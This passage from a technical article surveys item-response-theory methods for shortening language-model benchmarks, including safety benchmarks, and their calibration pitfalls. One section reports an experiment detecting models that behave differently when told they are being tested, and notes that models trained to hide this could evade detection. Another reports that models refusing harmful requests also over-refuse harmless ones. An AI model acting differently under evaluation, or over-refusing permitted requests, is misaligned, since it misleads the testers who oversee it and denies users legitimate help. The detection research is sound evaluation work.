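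They also built fixed subsets in the two ways described earlier, choosing questions by their summed information ("total Fisher") or by how much they reduce the training models' standard errors ("marginal Fisher"). The table shows the rank correlations at the smallest number of questions at which adaptive selection reached 0.90. Adaptive selection never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row shows the results at about 3,000 questions, where the researchers stopped.

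| Benchmark | Full size | Questions asked | Adaptive | Marginal Fisher | Total Fisher | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
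| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Wherever adaptive selection reached 0.90, it saved at least 80% of the questions, and on AIR-Bench it saved 99.9%. Fixed subsets chosen by marginal Fisher saved up to 99.8% on that benchmark. An earlier version of *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reported these two savings as 99.7% and 99.0%, which meant asking about 17 and 57 questions instead of 6 and 11. The number of questions at which a curve first crosses a threshold is evidently sensitive to details of the analysis.

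Random selection achieved most of the reduction in test length on AIR-Bench. With 38 randomly chosen questions, 99.3% fewer than the full 5,694, the rank correlation was already 0.93. Adaptive selection removed at most 32 more questions. It made a larger difference on Anthropic Red Team, where random selection needed more than 260 questions to match it.

The money saved can also be small. Collecting all the answers to SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio cost about $100 for 29 models, or less than $4 per model. The researchers recommend these methods mainly for evaluations that testers repeat often or that need expensive judges.

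### Why adaptive selection failed on SafetyBench

On SafetyBench, about 556 randomly selected questions were enough for a rank correlation of 0.90, while 3,000 adaptively selected ones gave only 0.82. Adaptive selection did better with 19 questions, reaching about 0.71 compared with 0.46 for random selection. But at 68 questions it was still at 0.70, and random selection had caught up.

The problem must be the questions the rule picked, since random questions scored by estimated ability also reached 0.97. A likely cause is unreliable estimates of discrimination. The researchers estimated the difficulty and discrimination of SafetyBench's 11,435 questions from the answers of at most 29 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which the standard estimation methods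 were developed. With so few models, the discrimination of many questions will be overestimated, and the maximum-information rule picks those questions first.

A second possible explanation is that the most discriminating questions cover only part of what SafetyBench tests. A version of marginal Fisher that spreads its choices across levels of difficulty did much better than the ordinary version, reaching 0.84 with 68 questions and 0.91 with 3,000. Anchor points, which represent groups of questions with similar answer patterns, reached 0.79 and 0.92. Both methods make the subset more varied, which would help under either explanation, so these results don't show which is correct.

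The researchers suggest a rule of thumb that adaptive selection helps most when discriminations vary widely. But on SafetyBench, which had the second most variable discriminations of the six benchmarks, adaptive selection helped only in short tests, while on SimpleSafety, which had the least variable, it clearly beat random choice. Noise from the small number of models, mentioned earlier for WMDP-Bio, may also inflate the variation on SafetyBench.

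### When a fixed subset is good enough

Marginal Fisher came within 0.05 of adaptive selection on all six benchmarks at the test lengths in the table. Total Fisher did noticeably worse on several of them, and worse than random choice on Anthropic Red Team.

Adding up information across models can lead to a poor choice of questions. Suppose eight of ten training models have an ability of 2 and the other two have an ability of −1, and the bank contains many Rasch questions of difficulty 2 and many of difficulty −1. Summed over the ten models, a question of difficulty 2 gives 2.09 units of information and one of difficulty −1 gives 0.86. Total Fisher therefore keeps picking difficulty 2 until those questions run out, however precisely it has already measured the eight stronger models. With a standard normal prior, marginal Fisher picks difficulty 2 for the first thirteen questions and then switches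 to difficulty −1, because by then an easier question reduces the sum of the standard errors more. Bunched scores like those on Anthropic Red Team could produce this situation.

The study also tried a simpler rule, adapted from a method called DISCO, that needs no ability scale. It ranks questions by how evenly the training models split between safe and unsafe responses. At the test lengths in the table, this rule matched or beat adaptive selection on four benchmarks but did much worse on AIR-Bench (0.83) and WMDP-Bio (0.81). A question that splits the models evenly is a good choice for testing a typical model, but not necessarily a very safe or very unsafe one.

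### What a rank correlation over ten models can show

For ten models without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared rank differences) / 165

If the short test swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, every model is in the wrong place, yet ρ is 0.94. If the least safe model moves up three places and the three models it passes each drop by one, ρ is 0.93. A test can therefore pass the 0.90 threshold and still misidentify the least safe model.

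The threshold, a rank correlation of 0.90, doesn't require much precision either. If abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and we treat the full-benchmark ranking as the truth, it corresponds to a reliability of about 0.82. That takes only 4.7 units of information, which leaves a standard error of 0.46. Six questions can supply this much if each has a discrimination of about 1.8 and a difficulty that exactly matches the model's ability. The AIR-Bench result is therefore plausible, but a ranking can pass the threshold even when the ability estimates are typically off by almost half a standard deviation.

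A single split of ten models is also weak evidence. If it gave a rank correlation of 0.90, the correlation among all similar models could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.6 and 0.98. Averaging over 70 to 100 splits removes much of the chance variation due to which ten models are tested together, but it can't replace testing new models, because every split draws on the same 29 to 82 models.

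Finally, rank correlation ignores errors that all the models share. If a short test made every model look five points safer than it is, ρ would still be 1. Such an error may not matter for a leaderboard, but it matters to a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a more demanding test, calibrating the questions on 75% of their models and testing on the other 25%, across 20 random splits. They mainly measured the error in the predicted full-benchmark score, which also includes errors that all the models share.

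About ten adaptive questions predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. The rank correlations were 0.92 to 0.94, and the tests used 97% to 99% fewer questions than the full benchmarks. With 25 questions, the error was only 4% to 21% lower. With 50, random questions predicted scores at least as well as adaptive ones on five of the eight benchmarks.

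The two studies got different results on HarmBench, where random choice did as well as adaptive selection in the six-benchmark trial. The trials measured success differently, and they may also have used different questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 296 HarmBench questions, about the number left after removing those that ask a model to reproduce copyrighted text. The HELM version includes about 100 of these copyright questions, and Stewart and colleagues found that a single ability explains results on that version poorly. They hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them. Always guessing the average pass rate would give an error of about 0.63. A two-parameter model with one ability had an error of 0.47, and a model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and copyright requests had an error of 0.26. If a few highly discriminating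 questions reflect mainly one of these abilities, a random sample may represent the whole benchmark better than they do.

Across the eight benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single ability explained 47% of the variance between models, while three abilities, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Ability on HarmBench and ability on SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, at −0.67 to −0.77, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused harmful requests more often thus tended to refuse harmless ones more often too.

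A plain average of all eight benchmarks is harder to estimate with a short test because it adds scores that partly cancel out. Scores from 25 random questions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with that average. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, so that it too counted strictness, the correlation rose to 0.82, a larger gain than any of their selection rules achieved over random choice. The reversed average is easier to measure, but it rewards refusing harmless requests, so it isn't a better measure of safety.

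They also built a fixed test of 25 questions for each of the three abilities. Compared with random subsets of the same size, these tests had 24% lower error for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm.

### Short tests and models that behave differently when tested

A safety tester may also want to know whether a model is behaving normally during the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated abnormal behavior by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every question in some runs, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or to questions containing a trigger phrase.

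The researchers looked for patterns of answers that were improbable at the model's estimated ability, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. They set the detection threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. The test caught 90% of the runs that targeted one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability. Comparing the model's new ability estimate, based on 40 questions, with an earlier one caught 84% of these uniformly cautious runs.

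Checking answer patterns works badly with the maximum-information rule, because no answer is surprising when a model has an even chance of getting each question right. The researchers ran this check on 196 questions, and 100 worked almost as well. A ten-question adaptive test may estimate a benchmark score well but still be nearly useless for this check. The models in the experiment were following a prompt, and a model trained to hide its behaviour could be harder to catch.

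### A production analytics agent

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* is about a different use of short tests, checking successive versions of one working system. The system is an AI agent for data analysis with tens of thousands of monthly users, and its benchmark has 519 questions. The researchers had results from 574 full runs. They calibrated on the earlier 287 and replayed the 287 that followed, so the calibration used no data from later runs.

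The table gives the average error in the predicted pass rate, in percentage points. The last column covers a fixed subset with questions from every difficulty level, scored with the blend of weighted score and score reconstruction described earlier.

| Questions | Random | Adaptive, Rasch | Adaptive, several abilities | Fixed subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 10.94 | 5.07 | 7.57 |
| 30 | 5.86 | 6.50 | 3.27 | 4.35 |
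| 50 | 4.41 | 6.46 | 2.81 | 3.28 |
| 75 | 3.49 | 3.51 | 2.39 | 3.05 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 1.97 | 2.65 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

Adaptive selection with the Rasch model did worse than random choice at 50 questions, about equally well at 100 and better at 200. If the Rasch model were correct, adaptive selection should rarely do worse, because it picks questions with at least average information. In a test of reasonable length, that is enough to make the reconstructed score at least as accurate as the pass rate on the same number of random questions. A poor starting estimate could explain such a result at 10 questions, but at 50 the more likely explanation is that the agent's answers didn't follow the model.

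The pattern of error also suggests a systematic fault. The error stayed almost the same between 30 and 50 questions, when chance errors alone should have fallen by more than a fifth, and then nearly halved by 75. Versions of one agent probably differ little in overall ability, so the rule would ask nearly the same questions in every run. If those questions depended on one skill, or had become easier since the calibration, score reconstruction would spread the same mistake over all the unasked questions in every run. Later in the test, the rule has to choose from a wider range of questions. By 200, it has asked most of the unpredictable ones, and the rest are mainly ones the agent almost always passes or almost always fails. This explanation is an interpretation, but it could be tested by breaking down the errors by type of question.

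The version with several abilities had the lowest error of the four methods at every length in the table. It chose questions by D-optimality, which favours skills the test has measured poorly so far, so it was less likely to use 50 questions on one skill. Unlike the Rasch version, it also allowed discriminations to vary, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

This version needed roughly 40% fewer questions than random choice, a much smaller saving than the 99.9% reported for AIR-Bench. With 100 questions, its error was 1.97 points, which random choice would need about 180 questions to match. With 200, its error was 1.03 points, which random choice would need about 330 to match. The goal here was to predict the pass rate to within a point or two, which takes far more information than roughly ranking ten different models.

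The trial also shows that a method can have a high rank correlation and still have large errors. One alternative reused recent results for many questions instead of running them again. When it ran 38.7% of the questions, its rank correlation with the full results was 0.963, slightly better than the 0.957 for a random sample of about the same size. But its average error was 4.62 points, compared with 1.79 for the random sample.

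### Why the team deployed fixed subsets

Adaptive testing with several abilities was the most accurate method, but the team deployed the fixed subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. At 200 questions, this choice lowered accuracy by 0.37 points. With fixed subsets, the evaluation system could run all the questions in parallel, without waiting for answers or keeping a separate ability estimate for each run. The team also knew the workload in advance. Because every version of the agent answered the same questions, developers could see which ones it started getting wrong after a change.

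That last benefit may partly offset the lower accuracy. If a fixed subset is slightly too easy, it is probably too easy for both the old and new versions, so much of the error cancels when developers compare them. The trial measured the error of single runs, not how often each method would miss a real decline in performance.

The researchers also applied the subset, without recalibrating, to 299 runs from five other families of agents, which used different models, tools and software. At 200 questions, its average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random choice. The subset had the lower error at eleven of the twelve test lengths they tried. The benefit was less consistent within single families. In one, the subset's rank correlation at 50 questions was only 0.14, compared with 0.31 for random questions.

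Calibration needed little data. A subset of 200 questions built from a single day's 14 runs had an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as the 1.40 from all 287 runs. The researchers suggest this was because the agent was mature and changed little from day to day. The 14 runs may also have been enough because sorting questions by difficulty takes less data than estimating their discriminations. The researchers still recommend recalibrating after major changes to the agent and running the full benchmark from time to time to check how far the short test has drifted.

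## When the computed information is wrong

A tester computes Fisher information from fitted success curves, because nobody knows the true ones. If the fitted curves are wrong, an adaptive test may choose poor questions or stop too early. The standard error doesn't show the problem, because it is computed from the same curves.

### Overestimated discriminations

The information formula treats each question's estimated difficulty and discrimination as exact. If the tester picked questions at random, overestimates and underestimates would largely cancel out, but the maximum-information rule favours questions whose discrimination is overestimated.

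Suppose that every question in a bank has a true discrimination of 1 and a difficulty that matches the model's ability, and that the calibration errors in discrimination have a standard deviation of 0.3. Any 20 questions then provide 5 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.45. The table shows what the tester would compute instead.

| How the tester picks 20 questions | Average estimated discrimination | Computed information | Computed standard error |
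|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 | 5.5 | 0.43 |
| Highest estimates out of 100 | 1.42 | 10.2 | 0.31 |
| Highest estimates out of 1,000 | 1.73 | 14.9 | 0.26 |

With 1,000 questions to choose from, the tester overstates the information threefold. A larger bank makes the overstatement worse because it contains more questions with large errors.

Van der Linden and Glas point out in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing* that any method that selects the best few from many candidates is likely to exploit estimation errors in this way. In their earlier simulations from 2000, as summarised by Olea, Barrada and colleagues in *Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2012), the adaptive test favoured questions calibrated on the fewest people, whether it maximised Fisher information or minimised the expected posterior variance. Under some conditions, 20-question tests drawn from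 a bank of 1,200 questions had larger errors in their ability estimates than tests drawn from smaller banks.

Olea and colleagues then ran their own simulations, based on an English grammar test with four-option questions. When they calibrated 788 questions on 500 simulated people, over 90% of the questions selected for some middling abilities had overestimated discriminations. The computed information was typically about 30% too high. At worst it was nearly 40% too high, which makes the standard error about 15% too small. With 1,000 people, the information was still 12% to 24% too high. In the middle of the ability range, the actual errors in the ability estimates hardly differed between the two calibrations, so the overestimation mainly affected the stated margin of error. Olea and colleagues expect the problem to grow as samples shrink, and calibrations on language models often use fewer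 than 200 models.

One remedy is to calibrate the bank twice, on separate groups of models, then select questions with one set of estimates and compute ability and information with the other. In the example above, the second set's errors are unrelated to the selection, so the computed information would be about 5.5 even with a bank of 1,000 questions. The drawback is that each calibration uses only half the models.

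Olea and colleagues also tried choosing questions by difficulty alone. This almost eliminated the overstatement but made the ability estimates less accurate, because it also ignores real differences in discrimination. A compromise that starts with nearly random choices and gives information more weight as the test goes on reduced the overstatement without making the estimates less accurate.

Calibration can also underestimate a question's information. To add new questions to a bank, a tester may give them to models whose abilities have already been estimated, and fit each question's curve using those estimates. Treating the estimates as error-free pulls the new questions' discriminations towards zero, as *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) explains. If the estimates have a reliability of 0.80, a new question's discrimination comes out roughly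 a fifth too low and its peak information about a third too low. The maximum-information rule would then select old questions over new ones too often. Averaging over each model's possible abilities, instead of using a single estimate, reduces this bias.

### Few models, many of them related

More calibration models would reduce all these errors, but only slowly. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) found in simulations that errors in question parameters shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, so halving them takes four times as many models. Testing the same model again does not increase N.

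Takayama and Shimizu suggest recording the probability each model assigns to the correct option, to get more information from each model. When they started with right-or-wrong answers from 100 models, adding probabilities from 50 more models improved the question estimates slightly more than adding right-or-wrong answers from another 100. The gain depends on how much the probabilities vary around the success curve, and Takayama and Shimizu had to assume that amount.

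The choice of fitting method also matters. Jiang and colleagues compared four methods in simulations based on six benchmarks, under 18,000 conditions. Classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could produce unreliable question parameters and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

A long list of models may also contain less evidence than it seems to. Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, and Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, warn that this makes estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose 200 entries come from 20 base models, ten from each, and the answers to a question from models with the same base have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 entries then estimate the question's pass rate only about as precisely as 36 independent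 models would.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, deal with this by choosing 114 models so that no two have patterns of right and wrong answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* instead averages over runs of the same models at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The extra runs make each model's results less noisy but can't replace a wider range of models.

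### Questions that no calibration model solved

If every calibration model fails a question, the answers show only that it is very hard. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all such questions effectively receive the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than the calibration models soon reaches these questions, and the adaptive test can't use the fitted curves to determine which of them are harder.

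Suppose 40 Rasch questions went unsolved and the calibration assigns them all a difficulty of 4, but their true difficulties are spread evenly from 3 to 9. A new model of ability 5 should solve about 14 of them. From these questions alone, the tester would estimate its ability at 3.4 with a standard error of 0.33. This estimate is 1.6 logits too low, an error almost five times the stated standard error.

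Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the curves regularly with results from newer models. Results from one strong model aren't enough, because they only divide the 40 questions into those it solved and those it didn't. Until several strong models have answered the questions, the tester would do better to report that the new model's ability lies above the calibrated range than to give a number.

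Another option is to predict difficulty from a question's text, as Truong and colleagues did for their question generator. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes such predictions as feasible for reading comprehension and multiple-choice factual questions but untested for multi-step reasoning, open-ended generation and interactive tasks. Testers are most likely to need harder questions for the untested kinds of task.

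### When difficulties change

A question is much easier for a model that saw it, with its answer, during training. The question's fitted curve doesn't change, so the tester treats a memorised answer as evidence of ability.

The effect on an adaptive test depends on how much the model has memorised. Suppose the model's true ability is 0 and it has memorised the same share of questions at every difficulty. In a long test, the rule moves toward the difficulty at which the model passes half the time. The table compares the resulting error with the error from a test of randomly chosen questions with difficulties from −3 to 3.

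| Share memorised | Overestimate, adaptive test | Overestimate, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 logits | 0.7 logits |
| 40% | 1.6 logits | 1.4 logits |
| 50% | no limit | 1.7 logits |

When half the questions at each difficulty have leaked, the model passes more than half of them, so the adaptive test keeps giving it harder questions until none are left. An ability estimate at the top of the bank's difficulty range may therefore reflect either leaked questions or high ability. A tester can check which by giving the model newly written questions of similar difficulty and seeing whether its estimate drops.

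Difficulties can also change without any leak, because different questions may be hard for a new kind of model. Suppose half the bank tests arithmetic and half tests factual recall, and arithmetic is two logits easier for new models than it was for calibration models with the same recall ability. A new model with a recall ability of 0 would settle at an estimate of 1, where it passes 73% of the arithmetic questions and 27% of the recall questions. The estimate describes neither skill, and a test that selected more arithmetic questions would give a higher estimate.

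Takayama and Shimizu saw signs of such differences between model families. In the MMLU benchmark's high school government and politics subject, models derived from Mistral mostly formed a separate group. Their estimated abilities differed from those of other models that assigned similar average probabilities to the correct answers. Similar differences may explain why ATLAS, the leaderboard method of Li and colleagues, made larger errors on later models.

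Designers of human exams check for this by comparing how two groups of equal estimated ability do on each question. A tester can do the same with old and new models, recalibrate the questions that have shifted, and use the stable ones to keep the ability scale fixed. This works only if enough questions are stable. If every question became one logit easier for new models, the comparison would not detect the shift, because it would look exactly like a gain in ability.

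### Related questions

Local independence can fail even when a model has no memory of earlier questions, because questions can share a factor besides ability. For example, each family of ProofGrid's proof-writing problems shares a trick. Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain that families matter much less in a related task, where models only check proofs, because checking steps of similar size takes much the same skill in any problem.

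We can estimate how much such families reduce the information. Suppose a test asks m questions from each family, and among models of equal ability, answers to questions in the same family have correlation r. The variance of the number of right answers is then 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if answers were independent, and the real information is smaller than the computed information by the same factor.

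With r = 0.3, 20 perfectly matched Rasch questions from ten families give about 3.8 units of information instead of the computed 5. If all 20 come from only two families, they give 1.4 units, and the real standard error is 0.86 instead of 0.45. The maximum-information rule can easily pick questions from so few families if one or two seem to have the sharpest questions.

Limiting the number of questions from each family would prevent the worst cases. Calibrating each family separately, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou did, keeps a trick that works on one family from distorting a common scale, but the tester then has several abilities to report.

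Hardy and colleagues looked for shared factors in more than 4,000 leaderboard models' answers to six benchmarks. Assuming a general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark gave better predictions than assuming a single ability, scoring 0.95 rather than 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But adding abilities only partly solves the problem, because under every structure they tried, some groups of questions remained more closely related than the abilities could explain.

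Even the questions in a single school subject may not measure one dominant ability. Takayama and Shimizu analysed the correlations between questions in each MMLU subject. In high school psychology, the main component accounted for 64% of the variance and was almost 13 times as large as the next one. In abstract algebra, it accounted for only 26% and was less than twice as large as the next one. Nearly half of the 100 algebra questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, so they gave no information under the fitted model. They might give some under a model with several abilities.

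### The same model under different conditions

A language model can give different answers to the same question because its output is partly random. The success probability already accounts for this randomness, but the computed precision is wrong when something shifts many answers together, such as the wording of the prompt or the way the tester extracts the final answer.

Suppose that a change of prompt typically moves a model's ability by 0.3 logits. A test that uses one prompt and has 100 units of information has a computed standard error of 0.1, but the typical difference between its estimate and the model's average ability across prompts is 0.32. Adding more questions with the same prompt couldn't bring the difference below 0.3. Dividing the existing questions among four prompts would reduce it to 0.18 without lengthening the test.

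Takayama and Shimizu compared results for 22 models that appear on two leaderboards. For HELM, they used records of whether the model's generated answer was right. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, they used the probability that the model assigned to the right option. The HELM data tended to give higher ability estimates, partly because the two measures define success differently. A model that assigns 60% to the right option usually picks it, but scores only 0.6 when the probability itself is the score. When they instead counted the most probable option as the model's answer, average accuracy on the two leaderboards became much closer, though results for individual models and subjects still differed in both directions.

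A question bank calibrated under one set of conditions may therefore give misleading ability estimates under another. The safest course is to keep the prompt, sampling settings and scoring rules the same as in the calibration. If that isn't possible, a few models can take the test under both sets of conditions to measure how far the scale has moved.

The model can also change, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Truong, Goodman and colleagues argue that a single ability estimate for such a system is out of date by the time a tester reports it. Testers can detect a change by comparing new estimates with old ones, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did for models told to act cautiously, but the comparison can't identify the cause.

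### Faulty questions

Selecting questions by Fisher information gives some protection against wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, strong models usually do no better on the question than weak ones, so its estimated discrimination is low and the rule seldom selects it. Hofmann and colleagues tested this on MMLU, using a published list of its faulty questions. Their 100-question adaptive tests contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, or about one in every hundred tests, compared with 0.75 in random tests.

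This protection is incomplete. If strong models fail a mislabelled question more often than weak ones, its discrimination is negative, and the rule may favour it for the reason given earlier. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* avoids this by removing such questions before the test. A fault can also raise a question's estimated discrimination. Truong, Goodman and colleagues report that one grader for GSM8K accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". If most strong models in the calibration happened to leave out the decimals, that question would appear to measure ability very well.

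The protection is probably weakest for the strongest models. If a question has a wrong answer key and every calibration model failed it, it looks the same as an extremely hard question. An adaptive test will give it to a model that passes everything else, then mark that model's correct answer as wrong.

Fitted curves can also help find faulty questions. Land and Bikel collected the answers of their 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They fitted two curves to each question, one in which the probability of a correct answer rises to 1 as ability increases and one in which it falls to 0. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models give the official answer less often, which suggests that the official answer is wrong.

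They flagged 874 questions this way. Of the 200 with the strongest evidence, 95% were mislabelled, and 81% of all the flagged questions were either mislabelled or had no clear best answer. The corresponding share among unflagged questions was 3%. The errors had three main sources:

- rules that had labelled answers automatically when the benchmark was built
- mistakes copied from older datasets
- questions with several defensible answers

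These figures depend on how Land and Bikel decided which questions were faulty. They used GPT-5.4 to combine the judgements of several strong models, so both the audit and the check on it relied on strong models disagreeing with the answer key. If those models shared a misconception, a correct answer in the key could be counted as an error. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten best models failed them, did nearly as well, with 91.5% of its top 200 mislabelled.

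Wrong answer keys may also expose contamination. Land and Bikel examined six reward models, which developers train to score other models' responses. On the questions identified as mislabelled, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the official answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. The labels might have been in its training data, or its developers might have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, but we can't tell which from the answers alone.

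Removing faulty questions can change a ranking, but the size of the change needs checking. Truong, Goodman and colleagues report that about 8.8% of GSM8K's questions contain errors, and that removing them raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 80.9% to 94.6% and moved it from ninth of eleven models to second. Removal alone can't explain that rise, because even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every removed question, its score would have reached only 88.7% (80.9 / 91.2), which would put it seventh. The researchers may also have corrected the grading of other answers, or the figures may contain an error.

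Deleting questions just because strong models fail them automatically raises those models' scores, so it is safer to have people review the flagged questions. On the hardest benchmarks, this review takes expertise. The answers in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, are so hard to judge that Land and Bikel treated every question as correctly labelled when they measured their method's accuracy.

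### Precision and validity

Even without these problems, when the curves are right and the standard error is exact, the tester would know a model's position on the fitted scale precisely but not whether the scale measures the intended ability. That is the scale's validity, which Fisher information doesn't measure.

A calibration program fits whatever ability scores best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. If a benchmark is meant to measure mathematical reasoning but models can solve its problems by recalling published solutions, the scores will largely reflect recall. The questions may still have steep curves and high information, because they separate models with good recall from those with poor recall.

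*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that the fitted scale can also differ from what a reader expects a score to mean. Giving different abilities to two models with the same accuracy is correct only if the discriminations reflect the intended ability. If they reflect formatting or some narrow skill, the estimate gives credit for that instead, and the maximum-information rule can make this worse by selecting mostly questions of that kind.

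The tester has to define the ability before judging validity. Truong, Goodman and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, about 22% of which didn't define what they measured. The tester can then check whether the questions cover that ability and whether the estimates predict performance on other tasks that require it.

Low validity limits what a longer test can achieve. Suppose the ability on the fitted scale correlates at 0.7 with the ability the tester wants to measure. A test with a reliability of 0.90 then gives estimates that correlate at 0.66 with the intended ability. Asking four times as many equally informative questions raises this correlation to only 0.69. Replacing the original questions with a set whose scale correlates at 0.8 with the intended ability would raise it to 0.76, even if reliability stayed at 0.90.
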